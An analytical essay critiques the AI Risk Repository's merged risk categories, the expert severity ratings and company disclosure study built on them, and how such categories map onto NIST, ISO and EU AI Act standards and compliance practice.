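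| Subdomain | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

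The first three have the same mean but different chances of catastrophe. That can happen because the expected severity multiplies each level by its probability and adds up the results:

S = 1p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + 4p₄ + 5p₅

Probabilities of 0%, 10%, 40%, 40% and 10% for the five levels give a score of 3.5. Probabilities of 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30% also give 3.5, although the chance of catastrophe is three times as high. The last column of probabilities is therefore more useful than the mean to someone who wants to prevent the worst outcomes.

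Another problem is that the subdomain for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm combines events with little in common. Suppose one expert gives a catastrophic cyberattack a 15% chance, a biological attack 3% and a disaster with autonomous weapons 1%. Another gives them 5%, 12% and 3%. If the three events are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.85 × 0.97 × 0.99, or about 18%, for the first expert and about 19% for the second. The experts would seem to agree, even though the first would spend money on securing power grids and the second on controlling access to dangerous pathogens. More rounds of the Delphi process might reveal this difference in their written reasons, but the score still wouldn't show it.

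Broad subdomains also have an advantage in the ranking, because adding another kind of event to a category can't lower the chance that at least one of its events becomes a catastrophe. If the repository team had given cyberattacks and weapons separate subdomains, each would probably have scored lower, even if the experts' beliefs were the same. Some experts may instead have rated a typical event in the category, and others the worst one.

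Saeri and colleagues note that experts may have imagined different routes to the same level of harm, and that the thresholds may not be equivalent. The thresholds for deaths and money clearly aren't. US agencies typically value a prevented death at around $10 million, so a million deaths would be equivalent to about $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold of $100 billion. The summary of the scale also leaves a gap between severe losses, which end at $10 billion, and catastrophic ones, which begin above $100 billion.

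The subdomains overlap too. Saeri and colleagues write that a case in which AI helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both weapons and dangerous capabilities, so fear of the same attack may have raised both scores. Competitive dynamics overlaps with almost every other subdomain, because the harm from unsafe systems released in a race falls under those subdomains. The percentages can't be added, and Saeri and colleagues caution against reading them as the chance of at least one catastrophe.

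The ratings are still good evidence that these experts expect a great deal of harm from the whole group of events in a subdomain. The experts also rated a scenario with "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures, and their estimate of the chance of catastrophe fell from 21% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks and from 17% to 7% for competitive dynamics. But Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that different experts may have pictured different measures, so the drop doesn't show which policy would achieve it.

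The study's experts also judged who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for addressing it. They rated users of AI and members of the public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks. They assigned most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. A rating counted as consensus if 90% of the experts were within one point of the median. The experts reached consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". This was even though the test is stricter at the top of the scale, where only two of the five answers are within one point of the median, compared with three in the middle.

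The responsibility scores, like the subdomains, combine several things, because Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as the obligation to act, the ability to act and a causal role in the harm. A regulator may have a strong duty to prevent fraud but play little part in causing it, while a company that sells voice-cloning software may have a strong duty and also contribute to the fraud. A single rating doesn't show which of the three the expert had in mind.

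### What companies admit to

For their company study, *Unmitigated?*, Saeri and colleagues sampled the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value and a random 100 from those ranked 101 to 1,000. They collected 539 public documents, including an annual report from every company, and searched them for 165 terms related to AI and its risks. The language model then labelled the passages this search found. They gave each randomly chosen company a weight of nine to produce estimates for the top 1,000.

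Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. An estimated 62% of the top 1,000 acknowledged none (95% interval 54% to 70%). The top 100 include oil companies, banks and food makers as well as technology companies, but 96 of them use AI in their operations or products, so most of those that acknowledged no risk use it. Saeri and colleagues invited 178 companies to make corrections, and 16 replied. Some of the others may manage AI risks well without publishing anything about them.

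Most of the companies' statements concern ordinary business problems, even when the category has a more dramatic name.

| Subdomain | Share of top 100 | Published example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfair discrimination | 41% | SAP warns that hiring software may repeat past bias |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 35% | PepsiCo expects attackers to use AI to improve malware |
| Fraud and scams | 29% | Blackstone worries about criminals impersonating its employees |
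| Devaluation of human effort | 25% | Qualcomm could lose intellectual property rights or face infringement claims |

PepsiCo and Blackstone describe how they themselves could be harmed, while SAP describes harm that software can do to job applicants. The categories don't distinguish between the two. Companies use annual reports to warn investors about threats to the company, so the definition of risk in these reports is close to ISO's, in which a risk is something that could affect the company's own objectives.

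Qualcomm's statement fits its category loosely. The definition mainly covers damage to people and industries that depend on human creative work, though it also mentions AI reproducing that work. Apple's published example is also about copyright, while the Japanese trading company Itochu writes about performers whose voices AI has copied without permission. Only Itochu's example is clearly about the devaluation of human effort, so the 25% doesn't show that a quarter of the largest companies worry about artists.

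The weapons category affects one of the study's main conclusions. Saeri and colleagues compared how often companies acknowledged each risk with how severe the Delphi experts expected it to be, and found no clear relationship. Spearman's rho, which is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one reverses the other, was −0.16, with an interval from −0.54 to 0.28. They name weapons and cyberattacks as the exception, a severe risk that companies do acknowledge. But all four of their published examples for this category concern cyberattacks. If the experts were thinking largely of biological weapons and the companies of malware, the two groups seem to share a concern only because the category combines these risks.

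### Would a company acknowledge "competitive dynamics"?

None of the 100 largest companies acknowledged competitive dynamics, and only one of the other 100 did. Wolters Kluwer, a Dutch publisher and software company, warned that "some vendors may be tempted to cut corners" to stay competitive, referring to other companies.

A company counts only if it connects competition in AI with the release of unsafe products. Many companies tell investors that they face strong competition, but that is not enough. A developer that wrote "we may release unsafe systems because our rivals are moving fast" would give evidence to anyone who later sued over an accident. Power centralization also scored zero in the top 100 and has a similar problem, because the companies best placed to acknowledge it would have to describe their own success as a danger.

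The zero may have more to do with how the researchers coded statements than with their search terms. The terms for this subdomain, such as "AI arms race", are narrow, but the researchers also searched for "AI" on its own and extracted the surrounding text, so they should have found most relevant statements. Palantir, one of the top 100, wrote that self-regulation would not be enough to combat "profit motives to mis-apply and carelessly deploy technology". The study uses this as an example of governance failure, but the repository seems to have put Critch and Russell's willful indifference, in which companies knowingly allow harm for profit, under competitive dynamics. By that standard, Palantir's statement could have received both labels, and the zero would have become 1%.

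The zero is also weak evidence about the most important companies in the race, because OpenAI and Anthropic were not publicly listed when Saeri and colleagues drew their sample, and only 13 of the top 100 develop general-purpose AI. Two of those 13 acknowledged that AI might pursue goals in conflict with human ones, while 11 acknowledged discrimination. This comparison is more informative than the one for competition, since a company can admit that its AI might pursue such goals without accusing itself of recklessness.

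Saeri and colleagues call power centralization, competitive dynamics and dangerous capabilities "blind spots". As they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper, a company may know about a risk and prefer not to mention it, so a risk's absence from public documents is weak evidence of a blind spot. Their finding does support the narrower claim that outsiders can't learn from these documents whether the companies take the risks seriously.

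### When a small share looks like a gap

Two of the repository's 74 source documents, or about 3%, mention AI welfare. Slattery and colleagues excluded papers on a single type of risk, so even a large literature devoted entirely to AI welfare would not have changed this figure. It is therefore weak evidence that the risk is small or that researchers neglect it.

The later studies don't fill this gap. Saeri and colleagues asked the Delphi experts about AI welfare but left the ratings out of the main results, because none of the ten kinds of harm on their scale included harm to AI systems. They had told the experts to adapt the column for human and civil rights. Many found this difficult, and some weren't sure whether the question was about harm to AI systems or to people. In the company study, no company acknowledged the risk. None of these results is an estimate of how likely AI systems are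 to suffer or how much it would matter.

Rao and colleagues compared each domain's share of the risks in an earlier version of the repository, the risks in developers' documentation and the incidents in the AI Incident Database. Malicious use made up 22% of the incidents, but 17% of the researchers' risks in the repository and 4% of the developers' risks. Misinformation made up 13% of the incidents, 6% of the researchers' risks and 10% of the developers'. They conclude that researchers and developers both have blind spots for these risks.

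The comparison doesn't support this for researchers, because the repository lists kinds of risk and the database lists events. Drunk driving might be one entry in a list of a hundred causes of road deaths, even though it accounts for far more than 1% of the deaths, and that wouldn't mean it had been overlooked. Similarly, a paper needs only one entry to cover deepfake scams, however many occur.

Rao and colleagues also interpret differences between the researchers' risks and the incidents in opposite ways. Socioeconomic and environmental harms made up 18% of the researchers' risks but only 4% of the incidents. They call the researchers forward-looking for this, because such harms develop slowly and journalists rarely report them. This explanation is reasonable, but it implies that the incident data overrepresent harms that are sudden and easy to report, including fraud. If so, the database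 can't also be used to judge how much attention fraud deserves.

Another weakness of the figures for developers is that they include duplicates. Rao and colleagues counted all 37,401 mentions of risks in the documentation, although nearly all the risk sections were copies. If thousands of others copied one company's warning about bias, that warning would therefore have a large effect on what developers seem to worry about.

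The share of documents that mention a risk at all is a better test for a blind spot. In the current version of the repository, 60% of the documents have an entry on cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, and 51% have one on disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale. Authors who list AI risks have evidently thought of malicious use, even if it makes up a smaller share of the repository's rows than of news headlines.

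## How merged categories enter standards, regulation and compliance

If regulators use a merged taxonomy, its mistakes would do more damage in regulation than in research. A researcher who finds a category too broad can split it in the next paper, but a company filling in a form for an auditor has to use the categories it is given, and may never look for a danger the form doesn't list.

The influence of merged categories on standards, regulation and compliance is easy to overstate. An official text may adopt the categories of the AI Risk Repository, cite them as one influence, or resemble them only because it covers the same dangers. The AI Risk Repository may also recommend a use that nobody has taken up.

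Useful texts for comparison include ISO/IEC 23894, an international guide to managing AI risk, and ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI. The generative AI profile of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) is voluntary American guidance. Developers of the most capable models can sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The British government published its *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) mainly for the public sector. Leone de Castris's *Developing a taxonomy of AI risks for organisations*, on the British website AI Standards Hub, proposes a "harmonised" taxonomy.

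| Text | Date | Link to the repository |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISO/IEC 23894 and 42001 | 2023 | None, since both predate it |
| NIST's generative AI profile | July 2024 | None, since the repository came out a month later |
| European Commission's code | July 2025 | Resemblance; its list of risks names no taxonomy as a source |
| Leone de Castris's proposal | Undated | Citation, as one of several influences |
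| *AI Risk Management Toolkit* | September 2026 | Resemblance; it has nine categories of its own |
| Saeri and colleagues' company study | October 2026 | Adoption of the subdomains, but in research |

None of the official texts adopts the 24 subdomains, and none appears to cite them. Official documents that name the repository seem to be rare. The MIT AI Risk Initiative states that policymakers use its resources and that the *International AI Safety Report* cites them, but that report is not binding. *Naming the unseen*, an article by the lawyers Previtali and Furtado, presents the repository to compliance professionals as a "meta-framework" that brings order to the field. The article may lead some companies to use the repository, but it gives the categories no official standing.

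### What the repository's authors recommend

Slattery and colleagues suggest that developers use the 24 subdomains as a checklist in design reviews, and that companies "demonstrate due diligence by documenting how they address each relevant subdomain". They also suggest that regulators base the type of rule on what causes the risk.

The checklist is the best of these ideas. A team building a chatbot for hospital patients would probably think of false answers and data leaks without help, but it might not consider that patients could stop calling a doctor because the chatbot is always available, or that people who write poor English could get worse answers. At half an hour per subdomain, a full review would take 12 hours, which is little time for a medical product.

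The documentation is harder to get right, because the company decides which subdomains are "relevant" and what counts as addressing one. According to Saeri and colleagues, ISO/IEC 42001 requires a statement that lists every control, such as a test or an approval step, with a written justification for including or excluding it. A company could do the same for subdomains, and name the specific events it considered under each. Otherwise, a team that tested only for malware could write "Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm: addressed", and an auditor would learn very little about what it had tested.

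Even a thorough record would not settle whether the company had met its legal duties. The European Commission's code, which independent experts wrote specifically for the AI Act, states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. An academic checklist can hardly have more legal weight. The record could still help the company show a court that it had considered a danger, but it could also show that the company knew of the danger and did nothing.

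Slattery and colleagues claim too much when they write that the repository's 1,725 examples of risks make "high-risk AI systems" a workable concept. The AI Act classifies systems as high-risk mostly by their use, such as recruitment. Regulators can't determine whether a system is high-risk from a list of risks without likelihood or severity. For the same reason, they can't use the list to find "safe harbors" for innovation, where risks are well understood and manageable. A subdomain may have many entries because nobody has found a way to manage its risks.

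### Why shares of the literature can't allocate regulation

The recommendation to regulators comes with numbers. Slattery and colleagues suggest that they could address the 37% of risks attributed to human decisions through training requirements, and the 42% attributed to AI systems through technical standards. (Elsewhere the paper gives the human share as 38%.)

These percentages are shares of the risk descriptions in 74 documents. They don't measure how often anything happens, how much harm it does or which remedy would work. If the team added one document with 100 finely divided risks, all attributed to AI, the AI share would rise from 42% to about 46% and the human share would fall from 38% to about 36%. A regulator who followed the percentages would then move effort from training to technical standards, although nothing outside the database had changed. A much larger share of the labelled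 events in the AI Incident Database is attributed to AI, but that share doesn't measure total harm either.

Attributing a risk to humans or AI also doesn't identify the remedy. Most entries on fraud and scams have a human cause, but training requirements won't reach scammers, while technical measures such as identity checks in voice-cloning software might. Most entries on unfair discrimination have "AI" as the cause, yet the people who choose the training data for a hiring tool may be the ones who need training. In their advice to developers, Slattery and colleagues note that many "AI risks" require human intervention in design, development or governance.

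A regulator can still use the causal codes to find entries. Someone drafting rules on staff training, for example, could filter for risks coded as human and unintentional. But the number of results does not measure how much regulation is needed.

### How official texts divide risk

The official texts use different concepts of risk. Leone de Castris distinguishes the "organisational" approach of ISO 31000, which the two ISO/IEC standards follow, from the "product safety" approach of the AI Act, in which risk is the potential harm to individuals and society.

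| Text | What risk means | Main division |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISO/IEC 23894 and 42001 | Effect of uncertainty on objectives | No fixed list of harms; the organisation identifies its own risks |
| NIST's generative AI profile | Probability of an event and the size of its consequences | 12 risks |
| European Commission's code | Probability and severity of harm, as in the AI Act | 5 types of risk, with 4 specified risks |
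| *AI Risk Management Toolkit* | A possible event that affects "your objectives" | 9 categories |

The 12 risks in NIST's profile include confabulation, data privacy, harmful bias and intellectual property. NIST acknowledges that it named some risks after an outcome, some after the thing at risk and some after a source. Its list therefore mixes causes and effects, much as the Domain Taxonomy does. In a footnote, NIST suggests grouping the 12 into technical failures, human misuse and effects on society. Data privacy appears in all three groups, which would be impossible under the repository's rule of one subdomain per entry.

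NIST also left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems, including only risks that had an evidence base in July 2024. A developer who used only this list would have no heading for a model that resists being shut down. The European code covers such a model under "loss of control", one of the four risks that every signatory must consider. Limiting guidance to risks with evidence avoids wasting effort on dangers that never occur, but the guidance becomes outdated quickly because AI capabilities change within months.

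The code sorts causes and effects separately. Its appendices, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces online, list five types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They list 37 possible sources in separate groups: 14 capabilities, 10 tendencies of models and 13 features of a model's release and surroundings. A signatory then works through these steps:

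1. List risks of the five types that the model could pose, using incident data, research and information about similar models.
2. Analyse the nature and sources of each risk.
3. Decide which of them are systemic, meaning roughly that they come from the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely.
4. Add the four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.
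5. Write scenarios for how each risk could come about, then analyse it and decide whether it is acceptable.

The first three steps require the developer to look for risks beyond those listed in the code, and the fourth ensures that it doesn't overlook the listed ones. The 24 subdomains could help with the first step but could not replace the last, in which the developer works out how a particular model might cause a particular harm.

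The code also lists "non-human welfare" among the examples that signatories must draw on, so it covers animals, which the Domain Taxonomy does not. But the chairs who led the drafting assumed that the duties would apply to only 5 to 15 developers.

The British toolkit has categories for financial risks and for "contestability and redress" (whether people can challenge a decision), neither of which has its own subdomain in the repository. The toolkit has no category for companies cutting corners to compete, a risk that a department buying software could do little about. A merged taxonomy of 24 subdomains is therefore broader than most lists, but it doesn't contain every list in full.

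### Where manipulation belongs

Manipulation shows how much depends on the choice of text. In the Domain Taxonomy, the short descriptions of at least five subdomains mention it:

- **Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale**: someone uses AI to manipulate public opinion or politics.
- **Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation**: someone uses AI to change the beliefs or behaviour of particular people for personal advantage.
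- **Overreliance and unsafe use**: someone exploits a user's trust in an AI system.
- **AI pursuing its own goals**: the system itself manipulates people to get what it wants.
- **Dangerous capabilities**: the system is able to manipulate, whoever ends up using that ability.

A sixth, on security vulnerabilities, mentions "system manipulation", which means an attacker manipulating the AI system rather than a person. A search for "manipulation" would find both senses.

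The official texts handle the same concept in other ways, and the duties differ more than the definitions.

| Text | Nearest category | What a company has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, list of banned practices | Manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm | Not sell or use such a system in the EU |
| European Commission's code | "Harmful manipulation", a specified systemic risk | If it has signed, always assess the risk and reduce it if it is unacceptable |
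| NIST's generative AI profile | Split between information integrity and human-AI configuration | Nothing; the guidance is voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 23894 and 42001 | No category of its own | If it follows 42001, assess its AI risks, which may or may not include manipulation |
| *AI Risk Management Toolkit* | Risks to people and the environment | Nothing; a department using it would ask about mental well-being |

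Suppose a companion app tells a lonely man that it will be heartbroken if he cancels his subscription, and he keeps paying money he can't spare. A coder could put this under targeted manipulation or overreliance. It fits human-AI configuration in NIST's profile, which includes "emotional entanglement". The EU code covers manipulation of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, so it doesn't cover one man's case, though it might cover the same tactic used on ten million users. The code also applies to the developer of the underlying model, who may not own the app. The AI Act's ban could apply to the app itself, but only if the harm is significant.

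A company that documented its work on "targeted manipulation" would therefore not have shown that it met the European code. It might have tested whether scammers can use its model against individuals without testing whether the model can shift the views of a whole electorate. A crosswalk could reasonably mark the two categories as "related", but marking them as "exact" would be wrong.

### Taxonomies written for standards

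Rokas Gipiškis and colleagues wrote *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) with standards committees in mind. The paper, which also objected to causes in the repository's list of effects, catalogues sources of risk in general-purpose AI and measures for managing them. They released the catalogue into the public domain so that standards writers could copy from it. The European code also lists sources of risk separately, though its drafters may not have taken this approach from the paper.

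Leone de Castris compared four frameworks: the two ISO/IEC standards, NIST's general risk framework and China's AI Safety Governance Framework. The resulting proposal has a technical layer for data, models and other components, and an application layer for how a system interacts with its surroundings. Each layer links risk sources, such as poor data quality, to hazards, such as inaccurate output.

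This is more useful to an engineer than a list of harms because it shows where to look for the fault. But the hazards also include "damage to property" and "damage to health and safety", which are harms under the definitions in most glossaries in this field. Leone de Castris describes the mapping as tentative and the first step of a larger project, and nothing suggests that a standards body has adopted it.

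JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, is doing the work with the most legal weight, writing standards to support the AI Act. Its draft on risk management, prEN 18228, appeared in May 2026 as CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The draft covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and includes damage to property or the environment when it can affect one of those three.

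The draft is explicitly "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations", whereas the ISO approach is. Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 therefore does not replace the European process.

CEN-CENELEC's draft standard gives companies a procedure for identifying risks rather than a fixed list of risk categories. The company describes what its system is for and how people might foreseeably misuse it. It then identifies hazards, the scenarios in which they matter, the hazardous situations that result and the possible harms. An annex gives examples, but it is informative, so companies don't have to use them. The draft requires objective criteria for which risks are acceptable, but doesn't set the acceptable level. A merged taxonomy could help a company think of hazards, but the company would still have to do the rest of the procedure.

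The standard is still a draft. *AI Risk Management* (2026), its listing by the German standards body DIN, shows a public enquiry from 11 September to 11 November 2026. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), CEN and CENELEC may skip the formal vote on delayed AI standards if the enquiry goes well, and leave the comments for the next edition. If they do so here, a flaw reported during the enquiry could remain in the first published version.

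A related standard, on quality management, is further along. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it as the first published standard in support of the AI Act. The regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert reports in *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) that it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026. A company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Golpayegani and colleagues note that the deadline for the full set of standards passed before the set was complete.

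The EU has also postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The amending regulation, which Future of Life Institute reproduces in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026. The new dates, given in the National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026), are 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

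### Agreement between texts that share sources

The AI Risk Repository's source documents include NIST's generative AI profile and the AI Safety Governance Framework from China's standards committee TC260. The repository's team copied risks from both into its database. Checking the repository against these official lists therefore can't independently confirm its categories, even if all three include privacy, bias and misinformation.

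It is easy to lose track of which document copied from which. The repository's present version draws on NIST's profile, which NIST published before the repository existed and so compiled independently of it. Version 2.0 of the Chinese framework, which Galdon Clavell and colleagues date to September 2025, isn't new independent evidence either, because a second edition naturally keeps much of the first.

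Other citation loops are longer. NIST took its suggested three-way grouping partly from the interim version of the *International AI Safety Report*. Both the interim version and the 2025 edition are source documents for the repository, and the MIT team points to the report's citations of the repository as a sign of its use. Leone de Castris drew on the Chinese framework directly and also on the repository. Gipiškis and colleagues discussed the repository in 2024, and its team added their paper as a source the following year. Treating all these documents as independent support for a category would count some of the same support several times.

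Categories can be correct even when the documents that support them drew on one another's lists, and NIST also consulted a public working group. To test how much a document's agreement with the repository supports a category, a reviewer can remove the entries from that document and closely related ones, then check whether the document's risks still fit the remaining categories. If "confabulation" still matches a subdomain with entries from twenty unrelated papers, the agreement is meaningful evidence for that subdomain. But citing NIST in support of a category is circular if the category depends mainly on entries from NIST and closely related documents.

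A danger that every list has missed is much more likely to turn up in court cases, incident reports or interviews with people harmed by AI systems than in another list by authors who have read the earlier ones.

### A company that ticks "privacy"

Suppose a software company sells an assistant that lets employers search and summarise staff emails, chat messages and door-badge records. Its engineers go through the 24 subdomains in a design review. Under "compromise of privacy", they try 1,000 times to get the assistant to reveal one customer's data to another, or to repeat personal details from its training data. Every attempt fails, so they write up the test and mark the subdomain as complete.

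The test is good evidence about leaks, because with no failures in 1,000 attempts, the true failure rate for attempts of that kind is probably below 0.3%. Then a manager at one of the company's customers asks the assistant which employees have been in touch with a trade union, and it correctly names seven people. The manager has permission to search the messages and the data never leaves the employer's systems, so nothing has leaked and the engineers' test would have scored this answer as a success.

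The review could have caught the problem in two places. The full name of the privacy subdomain mentions "correctly inferring sensitive information", which would apply if the assistant worked out the seven names from badge records and message times. But a form with room for only one word would list only "privacy". Surveillance is in another domain, where it shares a subdomain with disinformation, and the short description of that subdomain is about manipulating politics, public opinion and behaviour. A company that sells office software could honestly mark that line "not relevant" and complete all 24 lines without considering how its customers might watch their staff.

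Links between frameworks could spread the mistake. Galdon Clavell and colleagues map a leak of personal information to seven frameworks and write that one risk "discharges evidence against all seven regimes at the conceptual level". But they label the link to NIST's data privacy category only "close", and that category also includes unauthorised use of data and identifying people from anonymous records. They label the link to the AI Act "narrow", and it concerns attacks on confidentiality. A compliance spreadsheet that recorded all seven links as ticks would lose these qualifications.

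The employees' problem is also a legal one. EU data protection law gives special protection to data that reveal trade union membership, and the AI Act lists systems for monitoring workers' performance and behaviour as high-risk. Under the draft European standard, the company would have to consider how people might foreseeably misuse its product, such as a manager using it to look for union members.

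A better form would replace "privacy" with at least two questions. Can anyone obtain information they are not supposed to have? Can someone with permission use the system to watch people in a way that harms them? The engineers answered only the first. The second calls for different precautions, such as blocking searches about union membership, logging managers' searches, and letting staff see that log.

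### The case for shared categories

Companies' reports on AI are hard to compare when each company uses its own terms. Saeri and colleagues describe the first round of the Hiroshima AI Process framework, a voluntary reporting scheme that began in February 2025. Many of the 24 participating organisations gave high-level answers, and reviewers found the reports hard to compare or verify. Version 2.0, from May 2026, has more structured questions, but they still don't cover which risks an organisation faces or which precaution is meant for which risk. A company could therefore describe its whole process without naming a specific risk.

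A common list of risks would help with both. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 report some measure to manage AI risks, but they rarely connect it to a particular risk. A statement such as "We have an AI ethics board" doesn't tell readers which risks the board addresses. If the company had to enter the board next to "fraud" or "unequal performance", readers could at least ask what it does about that risk.

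Saeri and colleagues use climate reporting as their precedent. At first, companies reported emissions and climate risks in inconsistent formats. In 2017 an international task force recommended a common framework, and later standards made much of it mandatory in some countries. After the United Kingdom required listed companies to include emissions in their annual reports, those companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European competitors.

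One proposal would have companies report on AI risks in three tiers. All large companies would report on a small common core of risks, such as AI-enabled cyber threats. Companies would then add the risks their sector is vulnerable to, and the risks they are responsible for because of their role in developing or using AI. This is more sensible than asking a supermarket and a model developer the same 24 questions. A large bank that uses AI, for example, would report on cyber threats because of its size, on fraud because of its sector, and on multi-agent risks because it deploys AI systems.

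The main weakness of the comparison with climate is that emissions have a common unit and discrimination doesn't. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally whether it comes from a bank or a steelworks. The British result concerns companies that had to publish a measured quantity, which investors could track from year to year, so it doesn't show that companies would behave better if they only had to acknowledge a risk in words. A closer equivalent to emissions reporting would be a standard test, such as how often a model leaks personal data under fixed conditions, or a count of incidents under one definition.

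Shared category names also don't make ratings comparable. In the British toolkit, a financial loss is "catastrophic" above £1 million. In the expert survey that used the repository's subdomains, it was catastrophic above $100 billion. A department and a panel of experts could both call fraud a catastrophic risk while using thresholds that differ by a factor of tens of thousands. The toolkit also multiplies likelihood by impact, each on a scale from 1 to 5, so a rare risk with catastrophic impact gets the same score of 5 as an almost certain risk with minimal impact.

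The proposal for a common core includes "AI-enabled cyber threats", which is only part of the repository's subdomain "cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm". A disclosure rule based on the repository would therefore have to split that subdomain. It would also have to separate surveillance from disinformation.
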